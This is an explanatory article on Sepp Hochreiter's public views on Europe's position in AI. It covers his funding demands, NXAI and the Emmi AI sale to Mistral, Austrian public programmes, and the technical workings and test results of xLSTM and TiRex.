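# Sepp Hochreiter's public views on European AI competitiveness and sovereignty

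## Sepp Hochreiter and his account of Europe's position in AI

Josef "Sepp" Hochreiter, born in Mühldorf, Bavaria, in 1967, is a German computer scientist who heads the Institute for Machine Learning and the LIT AI Lab at Johannes Kepler University (JKU) in Linz, Austria. He is best known for the Long Short-Term Memory (LSTM), a neural network from the 1990s that Google and Apple later built into their phone software. In interviews and opinion pieces, he argues that Europe does first-rate research in artificial intelligence but leaves the companies, people and profits to the United States, and that China is also pulling ahead.

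The LSTM solved a problem that Hochreiter had analysed in his 1991 diploma thesis at the Technical University of Munich. A recurrent neural network reads a sequence, such as a sentence, one step at a time and carries forward a summary of what it has read. Training sends an error signal back through the same steps to adjust the network's numerical weights, and each step multiplies the signal by some factor. If that factor is 0.9, about 0.003% of the signal remains after a hundred steps; if it is 1.1, the signal grows nearly 14,000 times larger. Either way, the network fails to learn that a word at the start of a long passage matters at the end. The LSTM, which Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber published in 1997, adds a memory whose content passes from step to step almost unchanged. In the usual version, three "gates" control this memory, as the Wilhelm Exner Medal's profile *Sepp Hochreiter*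 explains. An input gate admits new information, a forget gate discards old information, and an output gate decides how much of the memory affects the result.

Most of today's chatbots use a later design, the transformer, which compares each word with the words before it. They are foundation models, large models that a developer trains on broad data and then adapts to many uses. Training and running them takes a great deal of processing power, or compute. A country or region has AI sovereignty if it can build, run and control the AI it depends on.

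In December 2023 Hochreiter and two partners founded the company NXAI in Linz, at first to develop the xLSTM, his group's successor to the LSTM. Netural's February 2024 announcement, *NXAI*, names the partners as Netural, a digital agency, and Pierer Digital Holding, an investment company. Netural's chief executive, Albert Ortig, took the same post at NXAI. Pierer invested several million euros before there was a product, according to *XLSTM* (2024), the Hannover Messe trade fair's summary of a podcast interview with Ortig and Hochreiter. Hochreiter therefore speaks about what Europe lacks both as a professor with a long record and as a founder whose company would gain if Europe supplied it.

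### Good research, and who earns from it

Hochreiter made this diagnosis before NXAI existed, in *Don't throw away your lead*, an undated appeal to mechanical engineers from the time when Linz was opening its AI degree course. He wrote that AI was booming on the American West Coast, in China and in South Korea. He urged Europe to leave the smartphone to others and put AI into the machines it already built well: "Our goal must be a smart lathe". He wrote that a lack of computing power and a shortage of experts held Europe back.

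The experts have since arrived, at least in Linz. In Ertl's *KI-Professor Hochreiter* (2026), an interview that the Austrian newspaper Kurier printed on 2 August 2026, Hochreiter puts the number of students in the AI programme at 3,000 and says they learn the techniques that Google and OpenAI use. He calls them a treasure that somebody still has to collect. Research is good and teaching is good, in his account, but the graduates go to Meta or Google. Pay is one reason. Language is another, and a less familiar one: many graduates come from abroad and would like to stay, but they speak little German, and local firms work in German. He adds that the region does little to help graduates start firms of their own. (His demands for capital and better salaries follow from this.)

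All of this testimony comes from one institute. Hochreiter says that one member of staff went to Meta, one to Amazon and others to Google, but he does not say how many graduates leave and how many stay. His most recent success also runs against the pattern. In May 2026 the French company Mistral AI bought Emmi AI, a start-up whose whole team had worked at NXAI, and paid mostly in its own shares. NXAI had held a stake in Emmi and now holds one in Mistral.

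His regular example is the LSTM. Hannover Messe paraphrases him as saying that it was mainly Silicon Valley companies that got rich with it. American companies indisputably used it widely. A biography on the IEEE Circuits and Systems Society's website lists Google's Android and Apple's iOS among the places where LSTMs run, and Google also used them to transcribe voice messages. It is harder to say how much money this brought in, because a phone's speech recognition isn't sold separately.

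The example also supports a narrower conclusion than the one he usually draws from it. No American company had to buy a European start-up or hire away its staff to get the LSTM, because the method was published in a scientific journal, open to every company, including European ones. Europe lacked a firm with the products, data and computers to use it, and keeping graduates in Linz would not by itself have created one.

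### The argument about cultural knowledge

Hochreiter's case for sovereignty goes beyond money. He made it most fully in Judex's *KI-Forscher Hochreiter* (2026), an interview in the Austrian business magazine trend on 25 August 2026. Just before this, he called almost all common fears of AI unfounded, including mass unemployment and human extinction. Monopoly was one of the few he accepted, along with the manipulation of voters and chatbots that feed people's prejudices.

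Hochreiter argues that the large language models are all in the hands of Americans and Chinese. He considers it worse that these models also carry human knowledge forward. Today's chatbots have learned from internet texts written by Americans, so they give information from an American point of view, with American moral ideas and an American cultural background. He concludes that Europe loses its cultural knowledge if nobody feeds it into the models. Asked what politicians could do, he answered that "we are too late", because nobody in Europe can dictate to American companies which training data they use. In his view, Europe can still preserve its own culture carefully, so that people can check later "what was really in the books".

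The premise about ownership holds for the best models. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, combines nine sets of tasks into one Intelligence Index, with equal weight on office work, programming, science, and general knowledge and reasoning. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the index in mid-November, followed by OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra (Artificial Analysis, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026). The table lists lower-ranked models, with scores from October and November 2026 on version 5 of the index.

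| Model | Developer | Score | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google, US | 60 | Artificial Analysis |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic, US | 59 | Artificial Analysis |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot, China | 46 | Artificial Analysis |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Anthropic, US | 36 | Artificial Analysis |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | DeepSeek, China | 32 | Artificial Analysis |
| Mistral Large 4 | Mistral, France | 26 | Maier (2026), in *Le Chonk on the Scales* |

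The phrase "Americans and Chinese" groups two unequal parties. At the end of October, the best Chinese model was 12 points behind the leading model, and the best publicly downloadable Chinese models were 26 points behind.

Taken literally, though, his sentence is wrong, because Mistral was building large language models in Paris well before August 2026. Hochreiter had discussed NXAI's shares in the company with Ertl three weeks before he spoke to trend. Mistral released Large 4 in October. *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* (Downing, 2026) reported that it scored 38 on the index of that time, the best for any model from outside the United States and China, though behind open models from four Chinese companies. Its later score of 26 is lower because the tests were made harder; the model itself had improved in the meantime. Still, Claude Haiku 5.5,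 Anthropic's small model, scores ten points higher.

Large 4 does better in programming. Mistral reports that it scores 48 per cent on a separate index for coding agents, level with the Chinese model GLM-5.3, and uses 47 per cent fewer tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per task.

Sovereignty does not require first place, however. Mistral has published the weights of Large 4, so a company or a ministry can run the model on its own machines, and no foreign supplier can switch it off. Nolan (2026), in *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model*, reported for Fortune that Mistral is using this as a selling point to businesses that fear losing access to closed models. The remaining dependence is on hardware. According to Maier, Mistral trained Large 4 in its own European data centres, but on 3,800 processors from the American company Nvidia. When the German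 government announced a partnership with Nvidia in October 2026, Glauner, Ommer and colleagues (2026), in *Kooperation der Bundesregierung mit Nvidia und europäische KI-Souveränität*, judged it sensible but no substitute for sovereignty in hardware and software.

Hochreiter's claim that models trained on American texts acquire American morals is plausible, but it has the weakest evidence of any step in his argument. Researchers can test it by asking a model, in several languages, questions from international opinion surveys and seeing which country's respondents its answers most resemble. Hochreiter cites no such measurement when he makes the claim. He also treats the web as American, although a good part of its English comes from Britain, India or continental Europeans writing for a wider public.

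He leaves out a second possible cause. After a model has learned from broad text, its developer trains it further on examples of the answers it should give, and much of how a chatbot responds to moral questions may come from that stage. If so, the slant comes more from the decisions of a few companies than from the mass of American writing. Chinese models can help separate the two causes. If they have learned from the same web pages and still answer moral questions differently, the developers' choices explain the difference.

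This matters for the remedy because a European developer can make both choices itself. Maier reports that Mistral's training data span more than 160 languages, including every official language of the European Union. The data may contain little text in some of these languages, and covering a language does not guarantee covering its culture, but "too late" still looks too strong. It is true of American companies' training data, over which Europe has little say. That does not prevent Europeans from training their own model or training an open one further on European books. NXAI itself had set out to build a European language model in 2024.

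Hochreiter instead proposes an archive, which is modest and probably worth having. Someone who doubts a chatbot's account of an Austrian novel needs a reliable copy of the novel to check it against. But the archive would not change chatbots' answers, and it would help only people who already suspect an error. His talk of Europe losing "all" its cultural knowledge is also overstated, since the books would survive under his own plan. Europe risks losing their presence in the chatbots that more and more people use to look things up.

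### Two other readings of the gap

Others share Hochreiter's worry. In November 2026, Euronews' *Tech-Gründer und Forscher warnen EU* (2026) reported a warning from founders and researchers that Europe must not sleep through the AI revolution. But people who know the field as well as he does disagree about how far behind Europe is and in which areas.

Kristian Kersting, professor of AI at the Technical University of Darmstadt, gave a much more optimistic account to Lüber (2025), in *We are at the very forefront of research*. He said in March 2025 that Europe is "not lagging behind at all when it is only a question of scale". He meant that Europe has the money to build at that size but had so far lacked the will. He argued that China got close to the American level quickly because it was resolved to take the risk. He also doubted that size decides everything, since smaller models can do the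 same work if one divides a task into parts.

Kersting conceded that the United States had more processing power than Europe's supercomputers. He also said that Aleph Alpha, a start-up in Heidelberg, had no foundation model to match those of the big American companies because it had raised around half a billion euros, while they could draw on tens of billions. He has an interest here too, as a seed investor in Aleph Alpha, which also funds a laboratory he runs.

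Kersting and Hochreiter agree that European research is excellent, a view one would expect from two European professors, but they disagree about how well Europe puts it to use. Kersting holds that Europe learns "better and more quickly" than America or China how to turn AI into concrete applications. He cites Celonis, a Munich company worth over ten billion euros that analyses business processes, and Black Forest Labs, which makes image generators. Hochreiter thinks Europe fails at moving research from the laboratory into business. Both can cite real companies, but a few successes cannot settle which outcome is typical. On small models, the record since 2025 is mixed for Kersting. Capable models have become much cheaper to run. Artificial Analysis found that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol matches the company's earlier flagship at about 15 per cent of the cost per task, but that saving, too, came from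 an American company.

Andreas Liebl, who heads appliedAI, a Munich organisation that helps companies adopt AI, is far gloomier than either professor. He told The Recursive in 2026 that Europe lacks the compute, electricity and model providers to keep up, and that his team expects none of this to change within three years. He said Europe's effort is "a factor of a hundred to a thousand smaller" than the American and Chinese effort, so even if its people were ten times as productive, it would still be at least ten times behind. In his view, a decision tomorrow to spend a hundred billion on a European OpenAI would take one to two years or more to have any effect. Liebl did not say whether the factor refers to money, chips or electricity, so it is best taken as an order of magnitude.

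More surprisingly, Liebl puts the gap in general intelligence between the large American and European providers at roughly one year. A hundredfold difference in effort would then produce a lead of about twelve months. His explanation is that once a capability exists anywhere, it soon exists everywhere, not least through open models. He concludes that Europe should secure its access to foreign models and concentrate on using them. This would mean working on systems in which many AI agents divide up complex work, on adoption in ordinary industry, and to a small extent on robotics. Adoption is also what appliedAI offers its clients, but Glauner and colleagues likewise see Europe's best chances of catching up in specific applications.

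Hochreiter considers this only a partial answer. A European factory can run very well on an American or Chinese model, but if he is right about the texts, anyone who asks that model about history or morals will still get a non-European view.

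## His calls for capital, computing power and better pay for researchers

Hochreiter wants money for computers, salaries and start-ups to counter the loss of companies and people. He first asked governments for it on behalf of his university institute, and later asked investors on behalf of NXAI. He has been raising money himself while calling European investors too timid. He may be right, but much of his evidence comes from his own fundraising, and an investor can turn down one company for reasons unrelated to Europe.

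### Seven years of asking

Hochreiter's first demands did not name a sum of money. In September 2019 he allied himself with AI Austria, an interest group of which he had been an honorary member since 2017. According to brutkasten's *AI Austria macht mit KI-Pionier Sepp Hochreiter gemeinsame Sache* (2019), the group and Austria's conference of universities wanted to combine their demands in one paper advising the federal government and the city of Vienna. They also wanted an Austrian site for ELLIS, a European network of laboratories for basic AI research. Linz got one, but the network does not build companies. Hochreiter later told JKU that research was going well and that a technology from the university had just gone to Amazon, adding, "But that's the problem".

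On 6 July 2022 Brandstätter (2022), a member of parliament for the liberal opposition party NEOS, told the chamber about a recent interview with Hochreiter in the newspaper Der Standard, headlined "Es ist zum Weinen" ("It makes you want to cry"). Hochreiter objected that the government's plans for a new digital university in Linz left out computer science and AI. Brandstätter said that the premiers of Brandenburg and Baden-Württemberg, the chancellery in Berlin and the Hasso Plattner foundation were phoning Hochreiter to ask him back to Germany. He added that nobody from the Austrian science ministry had called and that the minister, Martin Polaschek, did not know Hochreiter. This account is second-hand, comes from an opponent of the government and gives no exact date for the interview. It mentions no sums, and the calls do not show that anyone had offered Hochreiter a contract.

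Weidinger (2022), of the governing People's Party, answered the same afternoon that the minister was in close talks with JKU about the new university and that Hochreiter had submitted a project to the state's excellence programme. Two days later, in the debate before the vote on the university, the Social Democrat Holzleitner (2022) regretted that the government had not listened to voices like Hochreiter's, and members opposite called out that it had. Hochreiter stayed in Linz. He had also decided to stay in 2017, when Business Upper Austria (2017), the state's business agency, reported that the regional government was delighted and promised an AI strategy.

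In August 2026, Ertl reminded Hochreiter that, in a conversation before NXAI existed, he had demanded 60 to 100 million euros for more staff and computing power at his institute, and had not got it. Hochreiter replied that the refusal led to the founding of NXAI, which put 20 million euros into computing power straight away. Neither man said which government should have paid, or over how many years. The period matters because 100 million euros over ten years would be close to a grant that Austria later made.

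He had meanwhile turned to industry. In the summer of 2023 he presented xLSTM to 25 company representatives at a hotel in Zug am Arlberg and asked for more than 100 million euros. Hannover Messe's *Millions for XLSTM* (2024) reported that the guests were impressed but that nobody wanted to commit money unconditionally. Their caution was understandable, because his group had still not published a paper on the method by the following February and few outsiders could check it. One of the guests came from Pierer, whose digital holding company then took 37 per cent of NXAI, according to the legal directory Legal 500. In November 2023 another Linz start-up, 7Lytix, sought investors partly to pay for basic research with Hochreiter's institute, according to brutkasten's *7Lytix startet Kooperation mit KI-Guru Sepp Hochreiter und sucht Investoren* (2023).

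NXAI then aimed to raise 100 million US dollars before the end of 2024, according to brutkasten's *Hochreiter-Startup NXAI*. In November 2024 Invest in Austria, the national agency for attracting business, gave the target as 100 million euros by early 2025. By August 2026 Hochreiter was looking for 50 million. The search was in its third year, though he told Ertl he was confident of a solution soon. In November, NXAI and the robot maker NEURA Robotics announced that they would jointly develop a memory for robots, as Industriemagazin's *NEURA Robotics und NXAI* reported. The partnership may bring NXAI orders, but these would not be growth capital.

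### How he thinks Europe loses a lead

Hochreiter explained to Ertl how a European head start ends up as an American product. Google, Meta and Amazon outbid his institute and his company, NXAI, for staff. NXAI could pay more if it had capital, but European capital goes elsewhere. He says that pension funds at home invest in American venture capital funds, while private savers prefer savings accounts. American investors are willing to fund him, but they told him that 50 million was far too little and that he needed 500 million. If he takes American money, he says, "then the company is in the USA".

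Meanwhile, competitors are catching up, and Hochreiter says Google is assembling a team of 50 people to rebuild and improve what NXAI does, with more computing power than NXAI can afford. His workaround is to employ some of the institute's researchers at NXAI as well, so that they earn more and have more computers to work with. NXAI thus partly funds university research, which makes it harder to separate Hochreiter's interests as a professor from his interests as a founder.

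STOL, a South Tyrolean news site, quoted Hochreiter in early 2025, just after the Chinese company DeepSeek had presented a strong model supposedly built at a fraction of American costs. He pointed out that DeepSeek had spent a great deal beforehand to arrive at the cheap model. He said his side would have had the technology, "but never the team or the computing resources" to devise and test such a model. The published cost of a model usually covers only the final training run, but researchers also need computers for the attempts that fail, so a laboratory with few machines can test only a few of its ideas. Hochreiter also expected other groups, probably including some in Europe, to copy the result soon.

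The account is coherent, but the 50 million euros he wants may be too little. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend 650 billion dollars on data centres in 2026, according to a Bloomberg figure in DW's *AI* (2026). At that rate they spend the equivalent of 50 million euros in less than an hour. If Google wants to overtake NXAI by using more computing power, 50 million euros will not prevent it, and the American investors who called the sum too small had a fair point. The money would be enough only if NXAI's method needs far less computing power than its rivals' or the company picks markets that Google neglects.

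His argument about pay is stronger, because an employer that cannot match an offer from Meta will lose some of the people who get one. His claim that American money moves a company to America is less certain, though investors may well insist on the move when a small firm has few alternatives. He is evidently tempted himself, since Judex introduced the trend interview by mentioning the dilemma he would face if Americans ever offered a lot of money for his inventions.

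### Emmi AI and the price Mistral paid

Emmi AI, an NXAI offshoot founded in 2024, is the best test of this account. It builds models that imitate physical processes, so that engineers in the car, energy or semiconductor industries can run simulations much faster. Mistral's purchase of the company in May 2026 was one of the largest exits for an Austrian start-up, according to Invest in Austria's *Mistral AI acquires Austrian AI startup Emmi AI* (2026).

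The size of the deal is uncertain because the parties did not disclose the price. Ertl put it at 900 million euros when he asked Hochreiter whether Mistral had paid in shares, and Hochreiter answered only that most of it was in shares. Invest in Austria cited insiders who spoke of hundreds of millions. French Tech Journal's *Mistral AI Buys Vienna's Emmi AI In +€300M Bid* reported close to 300 million, in a mix of cash and stock. The lower figure has better support, though its sources are anonymous. At 900 million, Mistral would have paid nearly 30 million euros for each of Emmi's thirty-odd employees. Because Mistral paid at least partly in shares, the price also depends on how Mistral is valued, which may explain some of the difference between the estimates.

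Hochreiter calls Emmi a success, but its sale is an exception to his claim, made to Ertl, that the Americans either buy European firms or hire away their staff. Mistral, a European company, bought Emmi. DORDA, a law firm that advised on the deal, says that the whole team joins Mistral and that Linz becomes an official Mistral location, which is the kind of result that a policy to keep AI researchers in Europe would aim for.

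But the sale also supports part of his complaint. He says Emmi had trouble raising money too. The company gave up its independence about two years after its founding. A buyer that pays mostly in shares brings little cash into the region, and NXAI was still looking for its 50 million after the deal. Hochreiter tends to say "we" for Linz, Austria and Europe alike, but a sale that looks like consolidation from Brussels looks to people in Linz like the loss of a headquarters.

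### What public bodies paid for

Since the quarrel of 2022, Austria has launched public programmes that bear on his complaint about money. The excellence project that Weidinger mentioned was very probably Bilateral AI, a research cluster led by Hochreiter. It combines machine learning from data with symbolic AI, the older approach that uses explicit knowledge and logical rules. JKU's *Bilateral AI* gives a figure of up to 70 million euros, but that covers ten years and depends on a favourable review. STOL reports 33 million for the first five years, of which the Austrian Science Fund pays 60 per cent, or about 20 million, and the participating institutions pay the rest themselves. An even split of the full 33 million among the six institutions would give each of them 1.1 million a year.

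Austria has also bought a supercomputer, MUSICA, with sites in Linz, Vienna and Innsbruck. It cost 36 million euros in total, according to JKU. The Linz part has 80 nodes with graphics processors, the chips researchers use to train AI, and JKU's *MUSICA* names Hochreiter's cluster as an example of its use. The university expected regular operation from the third quarter of 2025. A year after that date, Hochreiter still listed computing power first among the things his institute lacked.

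AI Factory Austria, part of a European Union programme, is to offer computing infrastructure and advice to researchers and companies. According to APA-Science, its consortium consists of Advanced Computing Austria, in which the University of Vienna plays a leading part, and the Austrian Institute of Technology. *FZO 2025* reports that the government's research council, FORWIT, recommended giving AI Factory Austria 40 million of the 140 million euros that the Future Austria Fund had to distribute in 2025. FORWIT also recommended programmes to attract researchers from abroad, including people reconsidering a planned career in the United States. Those programmes would help with recruitment, but Hochreiter's problem is keeping researchers once they arrive. FORWIT was worried about later funding, because the 2026 budget gave the fund only 50 million euros and the council wanted 200 million a year.

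These three programmes total 109 million euros, slightly more than the most he had asked for. But he wanted a large sum for one institute, and the programmes divide the money among many universities and users. There is a decent argument for dividing it, since the state spreads its risk and researchers outside Linz also have good ideas. The DeepSeek example supports concentrating the money instead. If a new model takes one large team and one large machine, several medium-sized grants will produce good papers but no such model. Austria has in effect chosen to spread its funding, and Hochreiter's complaint is better understood as an objection to that choice than as a claim that no funding was provided.

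The newest project in Linz is a centre for physical and industrial AI on the JKU campus, announced in September 2026 by Plug and Play, a Californian network that connects start-ups with large corporations. The state of Upper Austria and five local companies, including the steelmaker voestalpine, are taking part, according to Tips' *EU-weit erstes Exzellenzzentrum für physische und industrielle Künstliche Intelligenz an Linzer Universität*. The centre is meant to bring international innovation into Upper Austrian industry faster, according to News.at's *Plug and Play eröffnet auf Campus der Kepler Uni Linz Zentrum* (2026). trend's *Plug and Play startet in Linz mit Industriepartnern* (2026) reports that Governor Thomas Stelzer wants the region to become one of Europe's leading places for applying AI.

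The centre may find customers for Linz start-ups and should also open foreign markets to them, but its main job is to help factories choose among technologies worldwide. It does not fund a larger institute or better salaries. It is also a little odd that the region turned to a Californian firm for the introductions when it has 3,000 AI students of its own.

### Timid savers or missing institutions

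Asked why Europe has so little capital for companies like his, Hochreiter blamed the mindset. Kersting also thinks the will is missing. Both are right that Europe is not short of wealth. In a speech that DW quotes, Luxembourg's prime minister, Luc Frieden, put Europeans' household savings at about 12 trillion euros and said that most of it goes into property and government bonds. NXAI's 50 million is 1/240,000 of that sum. The claim that "there is no money in Europe" is therefore wrong about how much wealth Europe has, though it is plausible as a description of where that wealth goes.

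His best example, however, doesn't fit his explanation. A pension fund that buys into American venture funds has accepted the risk of young technology companies, so timidity doesn't explain its choice. It presumably invests in America because it expects to earn more there or because the funds are large enough to absorb its money. Hochreiter calls this crazy, and it may be for Europe as a whole, but a fund manager needs returns to pay pensions. If European start-ups have earned less because too few investors backed them, each fund acts sensibly by investing in America but the result is bad for all of them, and appeals to courage will not change that. Hochreiter also gives no figure for how much European pension money goes into American funds, so the size of the effect is unknown.

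Philippe Aghion, the French economist who shared the 2025 Nobel Prize for work on how innovation drives growth, describes the same weakness but attributes more of it to institutions. He told DW that Europe needs long-term finance for research, more venture capital and "more pension funds". Hochreiter assumes that the pension funds exist but send their money to the wrong place, whereas Aghion wants more of them. Austria is a good example of why, since it pays most pensions directly out of current workers' contributions and so builds up little capital to invest.

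Marlene Schörner, who studies financial markets at the Jacques Delors Centre in Berlin, says bankruptcy law is another obstacle. Investors want to know what they will get back if a company fails, and the rules differ from one EU country to the next. A fund that wants to back start-ups in ten countries has to understand ten sets of rules, while an American fund can grow large in one market. European governments have tried for years to build a common capital market, with little success, because they have been reluctant to give up control over their national markets.

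Aghion gives some weight to attitudes. He thinks the United States embraced the computer revolution while Europe did so only half-heartedly, and he fears the same will happen with AI. But parliaments can vote for the remedies he proposes. One is a Franco-German version of DARPA, the American agency that develops military technology and played an important part in the early internet. Such an agency could fund a risky project years before a private investor would. xLSTM had reached roughly that stage at the hotel in Zug am Arlberg.

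Events since August are evidence against the bleakest version of Hochreiter's view. Five weeks after his interview with Ertl, Mistral raised three billion euros at a valuation of about 21 billion. Landauro and Howcroft reported in *French AI company Mistral hits $24 billion valuation in funding round* that the company called it the largest equity round by a private European technology firm. The EU-backed Scaleup Europe Fund led the round with the investment firm PSG Equity and South Korea's Samsung. So Europe can find large sums for an AI company, and the company can take foreign money without leaving Paris.

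Mistral is an exception, as DW also says, but it is worth only about a fortieth as much as Anthropic. A fund that puts hundreds of millions into an established champion does little for a firm in Linz that wants 50 million. If European finance has a gap, it may lie between the many millions that Pierer initially put into NXAI and the billions that Mistral can now attract. Hochreiter's experience fits that explanation, but it would also fit a simpler one, that investors saw NXAI's plans shifting and decided to wait.

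## From a European rival to ChatGPT to small models for industry

NXAI's plans shifted over time. In 2023 Hochreiter wanted to beat OpenAI with a European language model. By early 2025 he saw Europe's chance in small models for industry, and by 2026 in robots. All of these plans are based on xLSTM.

### What he promised, and when

In 2023 Hochreiter told Analytics India Magazine that his group was "so much better than GPT" and wanted to "kick OpenAI from the supermarket", though he admitted that he was working only on small datasets. He was keeping the method secret for now because he had earned nothing from publishing the LSTM and wanted to keep something in Europe. On 29 September, his university, JKU (2023), announced that he had won a German AI prize. It wrote that his language model had proved superior even to GPT-4, OpenAI's best at the time, with the only caveat being that the tests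 were "preliminary".

Hochreiter kept up this tone when NXAI launched. In JKU's *AI Made in Europe*, he said that xLSTM was a chance to "challenge the dominance of transformer models". In February 2024 Hannover Messe reported that he and his team wanted to beat all known models "in all categories" and were already using more than 1,000 graphics processors for this. When the xLSTM paper came out that spring, he wrote on X that NXAI had "started to build our own European LLM" (large language model). heise's *xLSTM* (2024), which quotes the post, adds that NXAI expected xLSTM to become the world's most powerful language model.

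By December 2024, Hochreiter was claiming less. NXAI had promised that its first full-sized model, xLSTM 7B, would "significantly" raise Europe's competitiveness in AI, brutkasten reported. The model has seven billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. At its release, he called it the best large language model "based on recurrent neural networks", a category that excludes the transformers behind ChatGPT, according to Hannover Messe's *A large language model from Europe for the world* (2024). He also called it the most energy-efficient language model in the world.

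A few weeks later he told STOL that the phase of ever larger models was giving way to industrialisation. He said small specialised models could now do well again, and that they "don't have to know everything about Goethe or the Renaissance". He added that if somebody builds small models for industry, "I see chances again". In August 2026 a Judex headline quoted him as saying "We are building the brain for robots".

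Hochreiter explains the change as a new phase in the technology. NXAI's chief executive, Albert Ortig, gave a more commercial reason in November 2024, when Invest in Austria asked him how a young company from Linz could compete with OpenAI or Google. He said industry was a niche that many large AI companies were "unwilling or unable to serve". Neither man called the change a retreat, but Hochreiter also told STOL that his side had never had the team or the computers for a model like DeepSeek's, which is reason enough to give up a race against OpenAI.

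The change was also less abrupt than it seems from the slogans. Hochreiter had been writing about smart lathes years earlier, and in February 2024 he was already developing xLSTM as a large language model for European industry. A year later he was offering industry models that leave out most of the knowledge in a large language model.

### How xLSTM works

His case for Europe depends on xLSTM needing less computation and memory than a transformer to process long inputs. A transformer compares each token with all the earlier ones, so a text of 1,000 tokens takes about 500,000 comparisons and one of 10,000 tokens takes about 50 million, a hundred times as many. It also stores an entry for every token it has read. A recurrent network such as xLSTM needs only ten times as many steps for the longer text, and its memory stays the same size. This suits factory machines, whose sensors send continuous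 readings to a small on-site computer.

The old LSTM had the same advantage and still lost to the transformer. In *xLSTM*, Beck, Pöppel and colleagues (2024) set out to remove its main weaknesses. One was that it had trouble revising what it had stored. Suppose a network reads a list and must report at the end which entry was most similar to a given example. Each time it finds a better match, it has to overwrite the old one, and the LSTM did this badly. Its input gate can only give a new item a weight between 0 and 1.

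The xLSTM replaces this with exponential gating, which lets the weight grow far beyond 1. It then divides by the sum of the weights to keep the numbers manageable. If the old item has a weight of 1 and the new one a weight of 148 (*e* to the fifth power), the old item makes up less than 1 per cent of the result.

The LSTM also stored too little. Each of its memory cells holds a single number, while the new mLSTM cell holds a square table of numbers, a matrix. At each step it updates the table *C* as follows:

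*C*(new) = *f* · *C*(old) + *i* · *v* *k*ᵀ

Here *k* is a key that labels the value *v*. The forget gate *f* fades what is already in the table, and the input gate *i* sets how strongly the new pair enters. To recall a value, the network multiplies the table by a query that resembles the value's key. A table 1,000 numbers wide holds a million numbers, however long the text is. *The Impossibility Triangle of Long-Context Modeling* (2026) gives the size of the memory as *d*² + *d* numbers per layer, where *d* is the width.

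A fixed-size memory must eventually blur or lose some of what it stores. Beck, Pöppel and colleagues tested this by giving small networks up to 256 random pairs to memorise within 2,048 tokens. They called transformers the "gold standard" at this task, and xLSTM did best among the other designs.

The second new cell, the sLSTM, stores each memory as a single number, and these memories can influence one another from step to step. It can therefore track a changing state, such as whether a sequence has contained an odd or even number of ones. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect, a network of sLSTM cells scored 1.0 on this task, a Llama-style transformer 0.03, and a network of mLSTM cells alone 0.04. But the sLSTM must process a sequence in order, whereas the mLSTM can process many positions at once during training.

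NXAI built its large language model, xLSTM 7B, entirely from mLSTM cells. This makes the model quick to train, but it gives up state tracking, the ability that most clearly set xLSTM apart from transformers. When Hochreiter advertises xLSTM's "state tracking" for robots, the evidence comes from networks that contain xLSTM's other type of cell, the sLSTM.

### What the experiments found

The 2024 paper compared networks of about the same size, each trained on the same 300 billion tokens. The table gives the results for the largest size, nominally 1.3 billion parameters. Perplexity measures how well a network predicts the next token, and lower is better. A value of 9 is as good as narrowing the next token down to nine equally likely candidates. Accuracy is averaged over six sets of language and common-sense questions.

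| Design | Perplexity | Accuracy, per cent |
|---|---|---|
| xLSTM (mLSTM cells only) | 8.89 | 58.5 |
| Mamba | 9.14 | 58.4 |
| Llama (transformer) | 9.44 | 57.0 |
| RWKV-4 | 9.83 | 54.8 |

xLSTM beat the transformer by a modest but clear margin. Its lead over Mamba, another design whose computation grows only in proportion to the length of the text, almost disappeared on the questions. xLSTM was therefore a good alternative to the transformer, but not the only one. heise pointed out at the time that nobody yet knew how it would compare with GPT-4 or Google's Gemini, the models Hochreiter had promised to beat.

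Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025), in *xLSTM Scaling Laws*, asked whether the advantage survives as models grow. They trained 292 transformers and 380 xLSTMs with between 80 million and 7 billion parameters, on 2 billion to 2 trillion tokens. To the results they fitted a formula for the loss *L*, the average error in predicting the next token:

*L* = *E* + (*A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β)^γ

*N* is the number of parameters, *D* is the number of training tokens, and *E* is the error that remains however large both become. The other letters are constants fitted for each design. xLSTM had a lower loss than the transformer for the same amount of calculation, across almost five orders of magnitude. Its memory requires less calculation than the transformer's comparisons, which leaves room for a larger network.

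The speed tests are more relevant to industry. With short inputs, the two designs took about the same time to produce a first token. With 16,000 tokens, xLSTM needed 30 to 50 per cent less time than a transformer of the same size. The saving is far less than a hundredfold because the comparisons are only part of a transformer's work. After the first token, xLSTM's speed did not depend on input length, and at 16,000 tokens the largest xLSTM produced each further token faster than the smallest transformer.

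These results show good efficiency at equal size, but not parity with the leading models. The transformers in the study follow Llama 2, a 2023 design. Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues left out hybrids that combine both approaches, as well as mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token. They measured speed on a single processor and did not test the models on actual tasks. The largest run took 8.5 × 10²² operations, just under the 10²³ that Hochreiter cites as the EU AI Act's threshold for a general-purpose model. All five authors, including Hochreiter, work at his institute, at NXAI or at both.

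### TiRex and the language of machines

The strongest evidence for the new plan comes from forecasting time series, which are sequences of measurements such as the temperature of a bearing every second. Hochreiter calls time series "the language of machines and processes" in his interview with Klein, *Sepp Hochreiter on building Europe’s AI future*. In 2025 his group presented TiRex, an xLSTM model that forecasts new time series without further training. It has 35 million parameters, 1/200 as many as xLSTM 7B, and they fit into 70 megabytes at two bytes each.

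*Foundation Models and Fine-Tuning* (2026), a survey of the field, explains how TiRex differs from many other forecasting models. Those models predict a short stretch, then treat the prediction as measured data when predicting the next, so early errors grow. TiRex treats the whole future as missing data and fills it in, which makes long forecasts more stable. The survey calls TiRex the only forecasting foundation model with a recurrent design, though a recurrent rival, TempoPFN, had appeared in October 2025. The *TempoPFN* paper notes that TiRex has to process a series in order, while TempoPFN can do much of the work in parallel.

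A university can train such a model. According to *TiRex-2* (2026), the successor's main training ran on two Nvidia H100 processors, compared with 3,800 Nvidia processors for Mistral's Large 4. Although the two models do very different jobs, the comparison supports the most convincing form of Hochreiter's argument, that Europe's shortage of computing power hardly matters in some useful fields.

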